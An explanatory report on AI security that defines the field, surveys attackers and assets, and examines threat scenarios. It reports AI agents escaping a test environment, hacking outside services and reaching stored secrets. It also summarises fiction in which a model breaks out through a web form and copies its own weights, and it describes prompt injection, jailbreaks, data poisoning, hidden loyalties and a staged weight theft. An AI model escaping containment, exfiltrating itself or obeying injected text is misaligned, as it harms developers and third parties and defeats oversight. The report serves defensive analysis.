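# The Security of AI Systems: What It Means and Which Failures Would Matter Most

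## The parts of an AI system and the people who might attack it

The security of an AI system is how well it protects its secrets, behaves as intended and keeps running when someone or something works against it. The system includes the trained model and the data, code, hardware, interfaces and people that a developer needs to build and run it. Most of the vocabulary comes from information security, the older field of protecting computers and the information they hold. AI security has its own literature because several writers came to believe that a break-in at an AI company could harm people who have never dealt with that company.

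In May 2022, Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a post about what it means to protect an AI system. Ladish worked on security at the AI developer Anthropic and Heim on AI governance at the research group GovAI, but the post gave their own views. They thought that developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) safely would take "extraordinary" security effort, for three reasons. First, AI developers rely on a huge amount of hardware and software made by others. The Linux kernel, the core of one widely used operating system, alone has more than 20 million lines of code. Second, most earlier attempts to secure projects this complex had failed, even when the stakes were as high as those of the Manhattan Project. Third, they expected the attackers to be states, which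 employ some of the world's best hackers.

That last reason was partly a forecast. Ladish and Heim expected states to steal from AI developers if they came to regard the technology as strategic, and granted that the danger would be smaller if they did not. The forecast seems to have held up. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and research, and the AI experts among them consistently reported that states were already targeting American AI. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, which is a small reason for caution about the paper's urgency.

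Before the 2022 post, Zabel and Muehlhauser's *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019) had already described two ways in which theft could end badly (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). A malicious or careless thief might be the first to use a world-leading system. Theft could also intensify a race between developers, leaving less time for testing. A footnote adds that even a company with a comfortable lead is more likely to use that lead for safety checks if its managers trust that nobody will steal the model while the checks run. Zabel and Muehlhauser presented all this as a common view among people who had studied the question, though those people disagreed a lot about how large each risk was.

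### From raw data to the user

Ladish and Heim described a system from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. The system also included cloud computers, systems for data cleaning, training and testing, and an interface for outside customers. All of these parts remain, and developers have since added agents, which are models that act through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. The computing clusters are also far larger. The computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Models also write more and more of the world's software, and Gekker and colleagues worry that this may spread insecure patterns faster than reviewers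 can find them.

Today's AI systems start with data. Developers scrape much of it from public websites and buy more from commercial collectors, so, as RAND (2024) noted, they have less exclusive control over it than over other parts of the system. An attacker could copy a private dataset, or plant material in a public source so that the model learns something its developer did not intend (data poisoning).

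The training code turns data into a model and contains much of the developer's unpublished know-how. An intruder who copies it may save years of research, and one who changes a few lines could affect every model trained with it afterwards. Securing the code alone does not keep the training recipe secret, because the recipe is also recorded in internal documents and known to the people who devised it.

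The code runs on a cluster, a large number of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. Attackers could stop a training run there or use the machines for their own work. Intruders did something like the latter in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. They reached its development machines and ran a program there without permission (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

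Training produces the weights, the billions of numbers that hold the model's abilities. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security researcher Justin Cappos says safeguards are "effectively meaningless" for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A thief who steals a model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads published ones. An attacker who could alter the weights in place would change the model's behaviour for every user at once.

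The internal tools around the model include chat, document stores, test systems and coding assistants. An attacker who got into them could read plans and passwords, or change code under someone else's name. In October 2026, the commentator thezvi reported in *AI #192* that red-teamers, testers who play the part of attackers, had got into Anthropic's Slack, its workplace chat, through flaws in other companies' products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase may also show a secret to an employee who is not authorized to see it.

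Customers reach the model through the public interface. An attacker could use the model under a false name, flood the interface with requests until it stops responding, or collect answers in bulk and train another model on them (distillation). The interface sometimes also reveals information the developer didn't intend to provide. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) relays a claim by Xint that a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes let researchers move reasoning traces, a model's intermediate working, from one model to another. Moving traces this way could make distillation cheaper.

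An agent has permission to do things such as read a mailbox or change a program. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text where the agent will read it, worded so that the model takes it as an instruction. The attacker can then use the agent's permissions without stealing a password.

Every other part of an AI system depends on suppliers and staff. Attackers can get in through a supplier. At Fireworks, the intruders who ran their own program came in through an outside cloud provider, and they also reached datasets and billing records. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, reports that attackers in that month's breaches also reached partly built AI models. Attackers can also trick, bribe or threaten staff, or just listen to them. The specialists at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and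 colleagues ranked these ways of exploiting people above every other threat to a developer's methods. They worried in particular about employees who reveal things in casual talk or conference presentations.

### What an attack can break

Information security has three classic aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches it, even though the model still works as before and the owner may not notice. Integrity means that nobody alters anything without authority. Someone who plants a false document in the training data violates it. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Someone who cuts the power to a data centre during a training run attacks it.

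The three aims do not clearly cover unauthorised "use", which the US standards body NIST lists alongside disclosure, modification and disruption in a definition that Ladish and Heim quote. A stranger can run a capable model on the owner's account without copying a secret file, altering anything or stopping anything from working. That would be a minor case with an ordinary database, but if the model can write attack code, using it may be the attacker's only goal.

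The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could try to get in or exert influence. Every laptop at a company is such a point. For example, a malicious browser plugin on a developer's laptop could copy source code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack on a developer's know-how alone, from breaking into outdated software to reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

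A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how they would go about it. Zabel and Muehlhauser also include which assets an attacker would most want and which are easiest to reach. For example, a criminal group might want money, have a stock of stolen passwords and a few months to spare, and look for customer records that it can sell or threaten to publish. A defender can also use the model to decide where not to spend money, since this group has little reason to tamper with training data.

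An insider is a person or an AI agent with legitimate access who uses it against the organisation, such as a researcher who copies a training recipe to a private drive before joining a competitor. An employee who accidentally reveals the same recipe at a party is not an insider in this sense, though the company loses just as much. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about many kinds of attack, especially those by the strongest attackers, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

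### Who attacks, and with what

Attackers differ in people, time, money and the access they start with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a scale that runs from one person with a few days and $1,000 to a thousand specialists with years and $1 billion.

Lone amateurs with public tools and spare time are the least capable attackers, but they do better than one would expect. Ladish and Heim give two examples. In 2020, hackers manipulated a few Twitter employees, got their credentials and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The group Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia. The culprits in both cases may well have been teenagers.

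Criminal groups have professional skills, months to work and equipment from earlier jobs. They want something they can turn into money. A well-known criminal group took billing information and digital keys to accounts in an earlier breach at Fireworks, which the company discovered on 6 October 2026.

A corporate rival may be no better at breaking in than a criminal, and it has more to lose if it gets caught. It can also hire a competitor's staff or sign up for the public interface like any customer. Unlike most thieves, it has the chips, data and engineers to turn a stolen training method into a better model. A thief without those resources can still sell to someone who has them, so a threat model that covers only the person who breaks in is incomplete.

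Insiders have little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but they already have access past most of the defences. States can combine money, hacking skill and inside access. They can get an agent hired, intercept communications, give their own people legal cover and keep an operation going for years.

AI agents are the newest addition to the list of attackers, and they appear in two roles, one of which is as a tool for human attackers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a November breach of an unclassified network that US intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. The intruders apparently used ARTEX, an AI-driven attack framework. Unnamed people familiar with the case say early signs point to China, but no official has said who was responsible.

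An AI system can also be the attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. They did this without an outsider having to steal a password. OpenAI has since raised the security standards for the environments in which it trains and tests models, which it says came at great cost and delay to its research.

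Attackers vary so widely that it makes little sense to call a defence good or bad without naming the attacker. Avoiding suspicious links defeats many amateurs and criminals. It does nothing against one version of Pegasus, spyware that the firm NSO Group sold to governments, because that version could take full control of an iPhone without any click by the owner. A badge reader on the server room door keeps out strangers, but not an employee who has decided to sell secrets. A limit on outgoing data may catch someone copying terabytes of weights, but a training idea can be short enough to pass on in a phone call. RAND found in 2024 that eight of the 38 ways it listed to steal weights were probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders, but feasible for states.

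Ladish and Heim gave the example of a developer who worries that a code-writing model might be a security threat, puts it in a Docker container (a common software wrapper that separates a program from the rest of the machine), and considers the problem solved. They wrote that this developer has failed to think like an attacker. A container may be enough for a program with ordinary bugs, but it is a much weaker barrier against a program that can search for a way out.

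People disagree about whether any company can hold off a determined state. A commenter under Ladish and Heim's post thought it was probably impossible without a state's help, since even the NSA and the CIA have not managed to catch every mole. He sketched an alternative in which a company designs, makes and runs its own hardware and software, and every change needs the consent of more people than the largest plausible number of moles. He conceded that this would be very costly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can start on concrete measures against weaker attackers today, but they too say that some of the measures needed against the strongest states may be unachievable without government involvement.

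## How AI security is defined and how it differs from ordinary IT security

People use the term "AI security" for at least three kinds of work. It can mean protecting AI systems from attack, such as by stopping a stranger from changing how a customer service model behaves. It can also mean using AI to break into computers or to defend them. A bank that has a model search its own software for flaws is doing AI security in this sense, even if nobody attacks the model. In discussions of the most capable models, the term often means keeping foreign states and other thieves from copying what a few AI companies have built.

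These meanings built up over about a decade. Gekker and colleagues describe the early field as mostly adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and training data that make a model fail. Early models did one narrow job, such as spotting fraud, inside a larger system. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, models began to write code and carry out tasks on their own. People then expanded the term "AI security" to cover protecting model weights, testing whether models help hackers, using AI for defence and containing AI agents that might be malicious. Gekker and colleagues include all of this in their definition and note that some people also include AI's whole role in national security.

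These meanings are easy to confuse, which matters when deciding what to fund. A government investing in "AI security" might pay for guards at a data centre, a model that finds software bugs, or research on making models harder to fool. A company could keep its weights safe and still sell a model that a malicious web page can hijack. A developer that publishes its finished weights doesn't need to protect them from theft, but its users still need to know that nobody has tampered with the weights they download.

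### Four definitions

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That month, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts disagree about what safety is but universally agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning. Experts do seem to agree on this core meaning, but published definitions of AI security differ considerably in cases less obvious than a hack.

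NIST's glossary entry *information security*, which takes its wording from a US statute, defines the field as protecting information and information systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction. The aim is to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. Because the definition covers only unauthorized acts, whether something is a breach depends on who had permission to do what. The entry doesn't mention an attacker, so a clerk who wipes the wrong disk by mistake has arguably caused a security failure.

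Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead use intent to distinguish security from safety. They define AI security as an AI system's ability to "remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. They define AI safety as its ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions. In their account, a security problem requires an asset worth attacking, an adversary who intends to attack it and a vulnerability the adversary can use. Their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored groups and malicious insiders.

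The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the security of an AI system as "the property of being resilient to technical interference". It gives cyberattacks and leaks of the model's source code as examples. Lin and colleagues quote the same wording from the 2025 edition. The report defines safety much more broadly. A safe system is one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", so a person with bad intentions can cause a safety failure.

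In a post from around 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defined securing AI as defending it against "malicious actors seeking to subvert a system or steal the underlying model", or the data that goes with the model. Like Bengio and colleagues, CSET puts misuse under safety.

### Accident and attack

Most people who separate safety from security do so by whether there is an attacker. When an AI system does harm, they call it a security failure if an adversary caused it and a safety failure if nobody tried to cause it. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on rules for AI agents, the same rule can be about safety or security, depending on which source of risk one has in mind. For example, "never delete the customer's files" is a safety rule if the worry is that the agent will make a mistake, and a security rule if the worry is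 that someone will trick it.

Lin and colleagues use an example from communications to explain why the difference matters. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can compute from the message with a public formula. Bob recomputes the number from what he receives, and if it doesn't match, he knows that noise has damaged the message. This works well against noise, but it doesn't protect against Eve, an attacker on the line who can change the message and compute a new checksum for it. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), where k is a secret key she shares only with Bob. Eve can still change the message, but without k she can't compute the matching code.

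A fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. If a model gives dangerous advice in response to an odd phrase that appears in one conversation in a million, a tester who samples ten thousand ordinary conversations will probably never see the failure, but an attacker who knows the phrase can cause it by typing the phrase. This is why safety engineers can often estimate failure rates from past data, while security engineers usually plan for the worst case.

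Qi and colleagues also describe an older distinction between the two, in which safety means stopping a system from harming the world around it and security means protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. The two distinctions usually give the same answer, but they differ when an attacker uses a system to hurt someone else, because there is an adversary but the harm falls outside the system.

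It can be hard to tell whether someone is an adversary. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, defines a security issue as one in which at least one party is malicious, but concedes that the boundary is blurry. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so ordinary users learn to push back by saying things like "I will get fired if you don't help". Someone trying to break the model's rules might say the same thing. Qi and colleagues add the case of users who try to provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

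The confusion also affects testing and policy. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that much red-teaming of language models explores what harm a model might do, rather than measuring how well it resists an attack. A developer can therefore report a lot of red-teaming and have learned little about the model's security. Qi and colleagues worry about a similar gap in law. If researchers call for "AI safety" rules and mean security too but don't say so, officials used to the nuclear field, where safety and security have separate treaties and institutions, may leave security out.

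### Five test cases

The table applies the four definitions to five cases to show whether the AI system of the company that built the model has suffered a security failure in each. None of the four sources discusses all five cases, so several entries are inferences from the sources' wording.

| Case | NIST | Lin and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
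| A paying user talks the model into giving weapons advice | Only if breaking the terms makes the use unauthorized | Yes | Probably not: misuse is a safety matter | Unclear: misuse is a safety matter, subverting a system is not |
| An executive orders a hidden loyalty | Only if the executive had no authority to order it | Yes, if the executive is a malicious insider | Probably, as tampering | Yes, if the executive is a malicious actor |
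| An agent breaks into another company unbidden | Only if the agent exceeded its own permissions | No: a safety failure | Probably not: a malfunction | Probably not: a malfunction |
| The model gives a wrong medical answer that nobody provoked | No | No | No | No |

Stealing a model's weights fits Bengio and colleagues' definition. The definition mentions leaks of source code and not of weights, but code is only an example, and a thief who hacks in to take the weights has carried out a cyberattack anyway.

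The paying user logs in with their own password, copies nothing and only writes a clever prompt, a technique known as jailbreaking. Lin and colleagues list defence against jailbreaking under security. NIST's general definition doesn't settle whether jailbreaking is a security problem, but the agency's later work on AI does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on learned systems, adds "misuse violations" for generative models to violations of availability, integrity and privacy. In a slide presentation, Vassilev describes misuse as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that an owner has put on a system, and by that standard the user has attacked the model.

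Some critics think this makes too much of jailbreaks, because when a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, the instructions tend to be naive and useless. Qi and colleagues reply that the developer built a guardrail and someone got past it, which is a security failure whether or not the bomb would work. They would rather study guardrails now, while little depends on them, than wait for models whose answers are dangerous. This seems right, though a count of successful jailbreaks doesn't measure the harm they did.

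A model has a hidden loyalty, or secret loyalty, if it is secretly disposed to advance one party's interests across many situations. The executive in the third case wants a model that secretly favours them, and has the power to order it. If security means preventing what the owner has not authorized, it is hard to say what went wrong when the order comes from the company's leadership. Bengio and colleagues have a separate entry for tampering, which they define as secretly interfering with a system's development to influence its behaviour, and that definition fits this case well. Rescorla's test fits too. He counts a malicious model provider as a security risk because customers have to trust that the provider isn't working against them. On his view, the company's own leadership can be the attacker, and the users need protection from it.

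No human attacker is behind the agent in the fourth case. Everyone would agree that the company it broke into has had a security breach, but Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, so for the developer this would be a safety failure. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) states that security concerns malicious actors "other than the model itself". Gekker and colleagues, however, include the containment of malicious agents in security. Their choice looks more useful after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, because the people who had to find and stop those agents needed the same skills they would have needed against a human hacker.

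A wrong medical answer from an AI system does not count as a security failure if nobody caused it deliberately. Vassilev and colleagues leave inaccuracy out of their catalogue, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) classifies errors made without malicious intent as safety problems only. If someone had planted false studies in the training data to produce the same answer, it would be a security failure, even though the patient would read the same words. An investigator therefore has to know what caused a bad output to classify it, and the cause is often unknown.

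The definitions agree on cases where an outsider takes a file and cases where nobody is attacking. They disagree about who is entitled to decide what a model should do and whether a machine can be an attacker. Neither question came up much with ordinary computers, because their owners set the rules and their programs had no goals that could diverge from those rules.

### What a learned model changes

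Programmers write ordinary software as a set of rules. Many security holes come from mistakes in those rules, but Rescorla notes that the software still behaves predictably in normal use. Developers train a model instead, and no document sets out what it should do with every possible input. The model may react strangely to a request that closely resembles its training examples, and it may answer the same question differently twice.

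This makes tampering hard to detect and hard to define. An auditor who examines a payroll program altered to send a cent from every salary to a thief's account can find the line of code responsible and say that it should not be there. But if someone plants training data that makes a model slightly too favorable to one company's products, there is no such line to find. The auditor would have to examine billions of numbers and know how the model would have described those products without the planted data. Honest developers can also cause behavior they did not intend. Rescorla recalls an attempt to make the model Grok less "woke", after which it called itself "MechaHitler".

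The contrast is limited, since few ordinary programs have a complete specification either. A developer can also take a cryptographic fingerprint of a finished model and check later that nobody has altered the file, but this won't detect tampering that happened during training. Developers can write down at least part of what they intend, and the more precise they are, the more an auditor can test. For example, "give the same rating when only the brand name changes" is much easier to check than "be fair to all companies."

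### One file that holds most of the value

Someone who steals a model's weights gets most of what the developer paid for, whereas someone who steals a bank's software doesn't get its deposits, customers or licence. CSET points out that the thief can also train the stolen model further to make it more capable. Rescorla puts the cost of the initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and Gekker and colleagues think that weights now represent billions in research and development.

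An intruder can steal an AI model from a provider's servers in the same way as a film studio's unreleased films or the secret keys that protect a bank's messages. Rescorla argues that this is not really an AI-specific risk, just the ordinary risk of keeping something confidential on a machine connected to the internet. But the thief can do more with a stolen model than with a stolen film, such as use it to write attack code.

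Two things limit the file's importance. First, its value fades. Rescorla reports that the best Chinese models, including the best open-weight ones, have historically trailed the leading American models by about six months to a year. If that gap persists, a stolen leading model is worth most in its first year, before anyone can download a similar one for free. Second, securing the file doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

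### Data that the model takes for instructions

Databases once had a weakness that attackers used constantly. If someone typed a command into the "name" box of a web form, the database would run it. Programmers learned to mark the contents of the box as data, so the database never runs them as a command.

Nobody has found an equally dependable fix for language models. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can tell them apart only through what it learned in training. CSET describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a web page by printing it in the background colour. The instruction is to treat the page as the definitive source, and a reader who asks the model for a summary never sees it. Rescorla's example is an email that makes the agent summarising it send the user's other emails to a stranger. He concludes that an agent's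 behaviour cannot be trusted once the agent has read anything from a third party.

People also fall for instructions in emails, and companies have long experience of limiting the damage. According to Rescorla, the best current practice for agents is similarly to assume that the model will misbehave and to restrict what it can do. A model that only summarises public web pages can mislead its reader, but it can't leak emails because it has no access to a mailbox. But people buy agents to work with mailboxes, files and payment systems, so a company that removes every risky permission also removes much of the reason for having the agent.

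### A program that can act as the intruder

A language model only produces output, usually text. In an agent, a surrounding program reads that text and carries out any request to use a tool. The same kind of error that produces a false sentence in a chatbot may therefore delete a file in an agent. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment and whose agent tried to delete all her messages.

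Traditional defences assume that a person is behind any attack. A computer worm spreads without help, but someone wrote it to do so. An AI agent that looks for a way out of its test environment may be acting without anyone's instructions, from inside the network and with valid passwords. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the study of how an AI system might attack its host computers as the fifth most cost-effective thing to work on.

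Security teams already know how to handle employees who might abuse their access. They give each person only the access needed for the job, keep logs, and require two people for the most sensitive steps. These measures also work on agents to some extent, and a company can record everything an agent does without the objections employees might raise. But employees don't usually share the same flaw, while a company may run thousands of copies of one agent at the same time, and if one copy is inclined to misbehave, the rest probably are too.

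### Why owners spend too little

Much of the harm from a failure at an AI company would fall on people outside it. Suppose, for illustration, that a security measure would lower the chance of a serious theft by one percentage point, and that the theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The measure is worth up to $20 million to the company (one per cent of its own loss) and up to $520 million to society as a whole (one per cent of the total loss). If the measure costs $100 million, a company that looks only at its own losses will not buy it, although society would be much better off if it did.

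Gekker and colleagues argue that each further layer of protection against the most capable states costs much more than the last, while the benefit spreads across society. They estimate that full protection would take at least five years and require government support, so they want governments to share the cost or make some measures compulsory. They also suspect that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that slows down for security may fall behind one that doesn't. Some of them work at Irregular, and their disclosure statement lists public-private partnerships among the recommendations that could bring it business, but their argument about costs and benefits is standard in economics.

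The same problem exists in ordinary IT. When a shop loses its customers' card numbers, the customers and their banks bear part of the cost. AI security differs in degree, and how much depends on how bad the worst outcomes could be, which people dispute. Companies also have their own reasons to spend on security. CSET thinks that the cost of training a model gives its owner a strong incentive to protect it. In 2026, OpenAI tightened its standards at high cost because it had to, but other companies had already suffered the break-ins.

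The argument also holds better for some failures than for others. A developer loses a lot if a rival gets its weights, so it will spend a fair amount to prevent that. It loses much less if its model helps a stranger attack someone else. An executive who wants the model to have a hidden loyalty does not want to pay for the audit that would find it.

### The ordinary way in

A sceptic might argue that focusing on what is new about AI is a distraction, because most breaches still come through ordinary weaknesses such as stolen passwords, outdated software and careless suppliers. The cases described so far mostly support this. The intruders at Fireworks AI, Twitter and Anthropic's Slack all got in through suppliers or by manipulating staff, and none of them needed to know how a neural network works. However, these few cases can't establish how most breaches happen.

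Basic security also seems weak. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to have a significant effect on cybersecurity in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. Vassilev and colleagues catalogue attacks specific to machine learning, but they also say that the damage may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model.

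The sceptic is right that a company should spend first on the basics. Gekker and colleagues agree, and want the field to build on existing information security and invent new methods only where AI requires them. But perfect passwords and fully updated software don't stop the paying user, the disloyal executive or the hidden sentence on a web page. An ordinary attack may also reach unusual assets. The password to a training cluster may be as easy to steal as the password to a mailbox, but the losses are very different.

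### The definition used from here on

This report uses "security" in a broad sense. A system is secure if it keeps its secrets, behaves as intended and keeps running when someone or something, including an AI agent, tries to undermine it. Intended behaviour is what the developer openly tells users and overseers to expect, so a hidden loyalty that an executive secretly orders doesn't count as intended.

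On this definition, the stolen weights and the hidden loyalty are security failures. The weapons advice is also one if the developer meant the model to refuse, and the break-in that nobody asked for is one because the agent went beyond its owner's limits. The wrong medical answer is a security failure only if somebody planted it.

The definition excludes accidents, however severe, and harm from a model that does exactly what its developer openly built it to do, such as one sold for hacking. It also excludes most uses of AI to attack or defend other computers, unless the target is itself an AI system or the attacker got the model through a security failure. The definition doesn't depend on severity, so it includes both a jailbreak that yields a useless recipe and the theft of the world's most capable model.

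## How concrete scenarios help, and how they mislead

A company can't use a definition this broad to decide what to worry about first, and a list of weaknesses doesn't help much either. Suppose an audit of an AI developer finds that nobody watches outgoing traffic at night, that forty people have administrator rights and that a supplier runs outdated software. The company should fix all of this, but the list doesn't show whether an attacker could combine the weaknesses to do something terrible, or whether one of them matters far more than the rest.

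A scenario is a concrete story of one security failure, from the attacker's first step to the final harm. To write one, an author has to choose an attacker, connect the steps and explain where the harm comes from. Ladish and Heim recommend imagining such stories when thinking about AI security. Chin (2025) complains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people mostly discuss extinction from AI in vague terms and rarely set out, step by step, how today's systems could cause it.

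Writing the story also raises questions that a list wouldn't. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), Chinese leaders want to steal an American company's best model and expect only one chance, because the company will notice and improve its security. They can take the current model now, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it. A defender who has thought about that choice will be especially watchful in the weeks before a planned security upgrade.

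### Eight questions for any scenario

1. Who attacks? The answer determines how much money, skill and time the attacker has.
2. What are they after? Someone who wants to use a model needs a copy of the weights, while someone who wants to hurt its owner may prefer to corrupt them.
3. How do they get in? A scenario should name a particular person, program or supplier that lets the attacker through.
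4. What do they hold afterwards? It could be a password, a file or a hidden behaviour in a model that other people run.
5. What else do they need? A stolen model needs chips to run on, and a planted bug is useless to an attacker who can't find it again.
6. What harm follows? The answer should say who gets hurt and how.
7. When does anyone notice? It could be before the attacker finishes, a year later or never.
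8. Can anyone undo it? A company can change a stolen password in a minute, but it can't take back a copied file.

A scenario should explain the harm as well as the break-in, though it is easy to leave the harm to the reader's imagination. *Threat Models (AI)*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher Rohin Shah, who similarly wants an account of both how people get to artificial general intelligence and how it then leads to catastrophe.

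### Three published stories

The story that Ladish and Heim recommend, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022), is fiction. A researcher starts an overnight training run and goes out to the bars, and the model suddenly becomes much more capable. In its training text it finds a dialogue with an evil AI called Clippy, and it begins to consider that it might be Clippy. Seizing control of its own reward would bring it so much reward that even a tiny chance of succeeding changes its choices. The developers have given it live internet access so that it can practise on real websites. It breaks into one of them by typing a database command into a badly written web form, an old attack that programmers have learned to block, and copies out its own 50 terabytes of weights. Within days it has stolen cryptocurrency, rented computers and infected about a billion devices.

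The theft in *AI 2027* takes place in February 2027 at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Chinese spies use an employee's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers that run copies of Agent-2, the company's best model. The weights are encrypted, so the spies extract the keys through a side channel, working them out from traces that computation leaves in the hardware. Each server then sends out about 4% of the weights, slowly enough to avoid a major spike in traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

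The scenario in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) is set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese operatives trick several engineers at an AI company into giving up their credentials, then use the access to study how the company filters its training data. They flood public code repositories with material designed to pass the filters. The company's next coding agent, used by millions of software engineers, writes subtle security bugs whenever it recognises an American codebase.

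| Question | Runaway model | Theft of Agent-2 | Poisoned coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The model itself | Chinese intelligence, through an insider's access | Chinese intelligence |
| What are they after? | An enormous reward that nobody can interrupt | The best American model | A way into American software everywhere |
| How do they get in? | The model gets out, through a web form | Administrator credentials | Phished credentials, then planted public code |
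| What do they hold afterwards? | A free copy of the model | A full copy of the weights | Hidden behaviour in a model that others run |
| What else do they need? | Money and a great many computers | Chips and engineers to run the model | Wide adoption, and people to find and use the bugs |
| What harm follows? | The model destroys humanity | A stronger rival and a tenser arms race | Intruders control banks, military systems and infrastructure |
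| When does anyone notice? | The next Wednesday, once it has spread worldwide | The same morning | After nine months |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | No, and retaliation does little damage | Only by rewriting years of software |

The stories differ a lot in how much an earlier alarm would help. If someone had noticed the runaway model on its first night, they might have stopped it at a single rented machine. Discovering the poisoned agent earlier would have reduced the amount of suspect code to replace. In the Agent-2 story, the alarm comes within hours but the weights still aren't recovered, so an alarm would help only if it came in time to stop the transfer.

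### Which steps carry the weight

Almost everything in Gwern's story depends on the overnight leap in ability, which is also the step with the least support. Gwern links the story to a long list of research papers, but offers six possible causes for the leap, each introduced with "perhaps", from a lucky line of code to a faulty chip. Gwern also concedes that such a small model was unlikely to get that far. The escape is more believable. In a footnote, Gwern describes an acquaintance who accidentally got control of a web server with an ordinary page request and finished copying the site before anyone noticed. That is only an anecdote, but OpenAI's models did break out of a test environment in July 2026.

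The theft of Agent-2 depends on an insider's access. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) assumes that about 0.5% of the roughly 1,000 people with access to the leading company's research secrets, or five people, are leaking them to the other side. He says this rate roughly matches the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees. However, someone who leaks research ideas doesn't necessarily have administrator rights on the servers, so the estimate is better evidence for spies in general than for this theft.

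Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops, and they largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Their prediction is much weaker than the claim that China will do it by this method in February 2027, and people who attend such workshops may worry more than their colleagues. Dean expects the US government to find out about such a theft within a month, so the story's same-morning alert is at the quick end of his range.

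Kokotajlo and colleagues give less support for their account of how governments react. In their story, the US president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. Real governments might do this, or they might start talks. Much of the harm depends on that choice, and a detailed account of the servers doesn't help predict it.

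In the story of the coding agent, the planted data has to get past the filters, enter the training run and teach the model exactly the intended behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of public training data a "spray and pray" operation because attackers can't control any of those things precisely. Their fictional operatives therefore break in first to study the filters. The break-in makes their success more believable but adds another step that could fail.

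The story gives little support for its jump from bugs to national disaster. The bugs have to be rare enough to pass for ordinary mistakes, yet the attackers use a "surge" of them to take over banks, military systems and factories. Both could be true if the attackers know what kind of bug to look for. But much of the affected code would sit on private servers, and the story doesn't explain how the attackers find the bugs there.

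### Why a vivid story feels likely

An insider stealing a model's weights in February 2027 can't be more likely than someone stealing them at some point, because the first is one case of the second. But people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a general one, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Every added detail lowers a story's probability, so a story that needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, comes true only about a third of the time.

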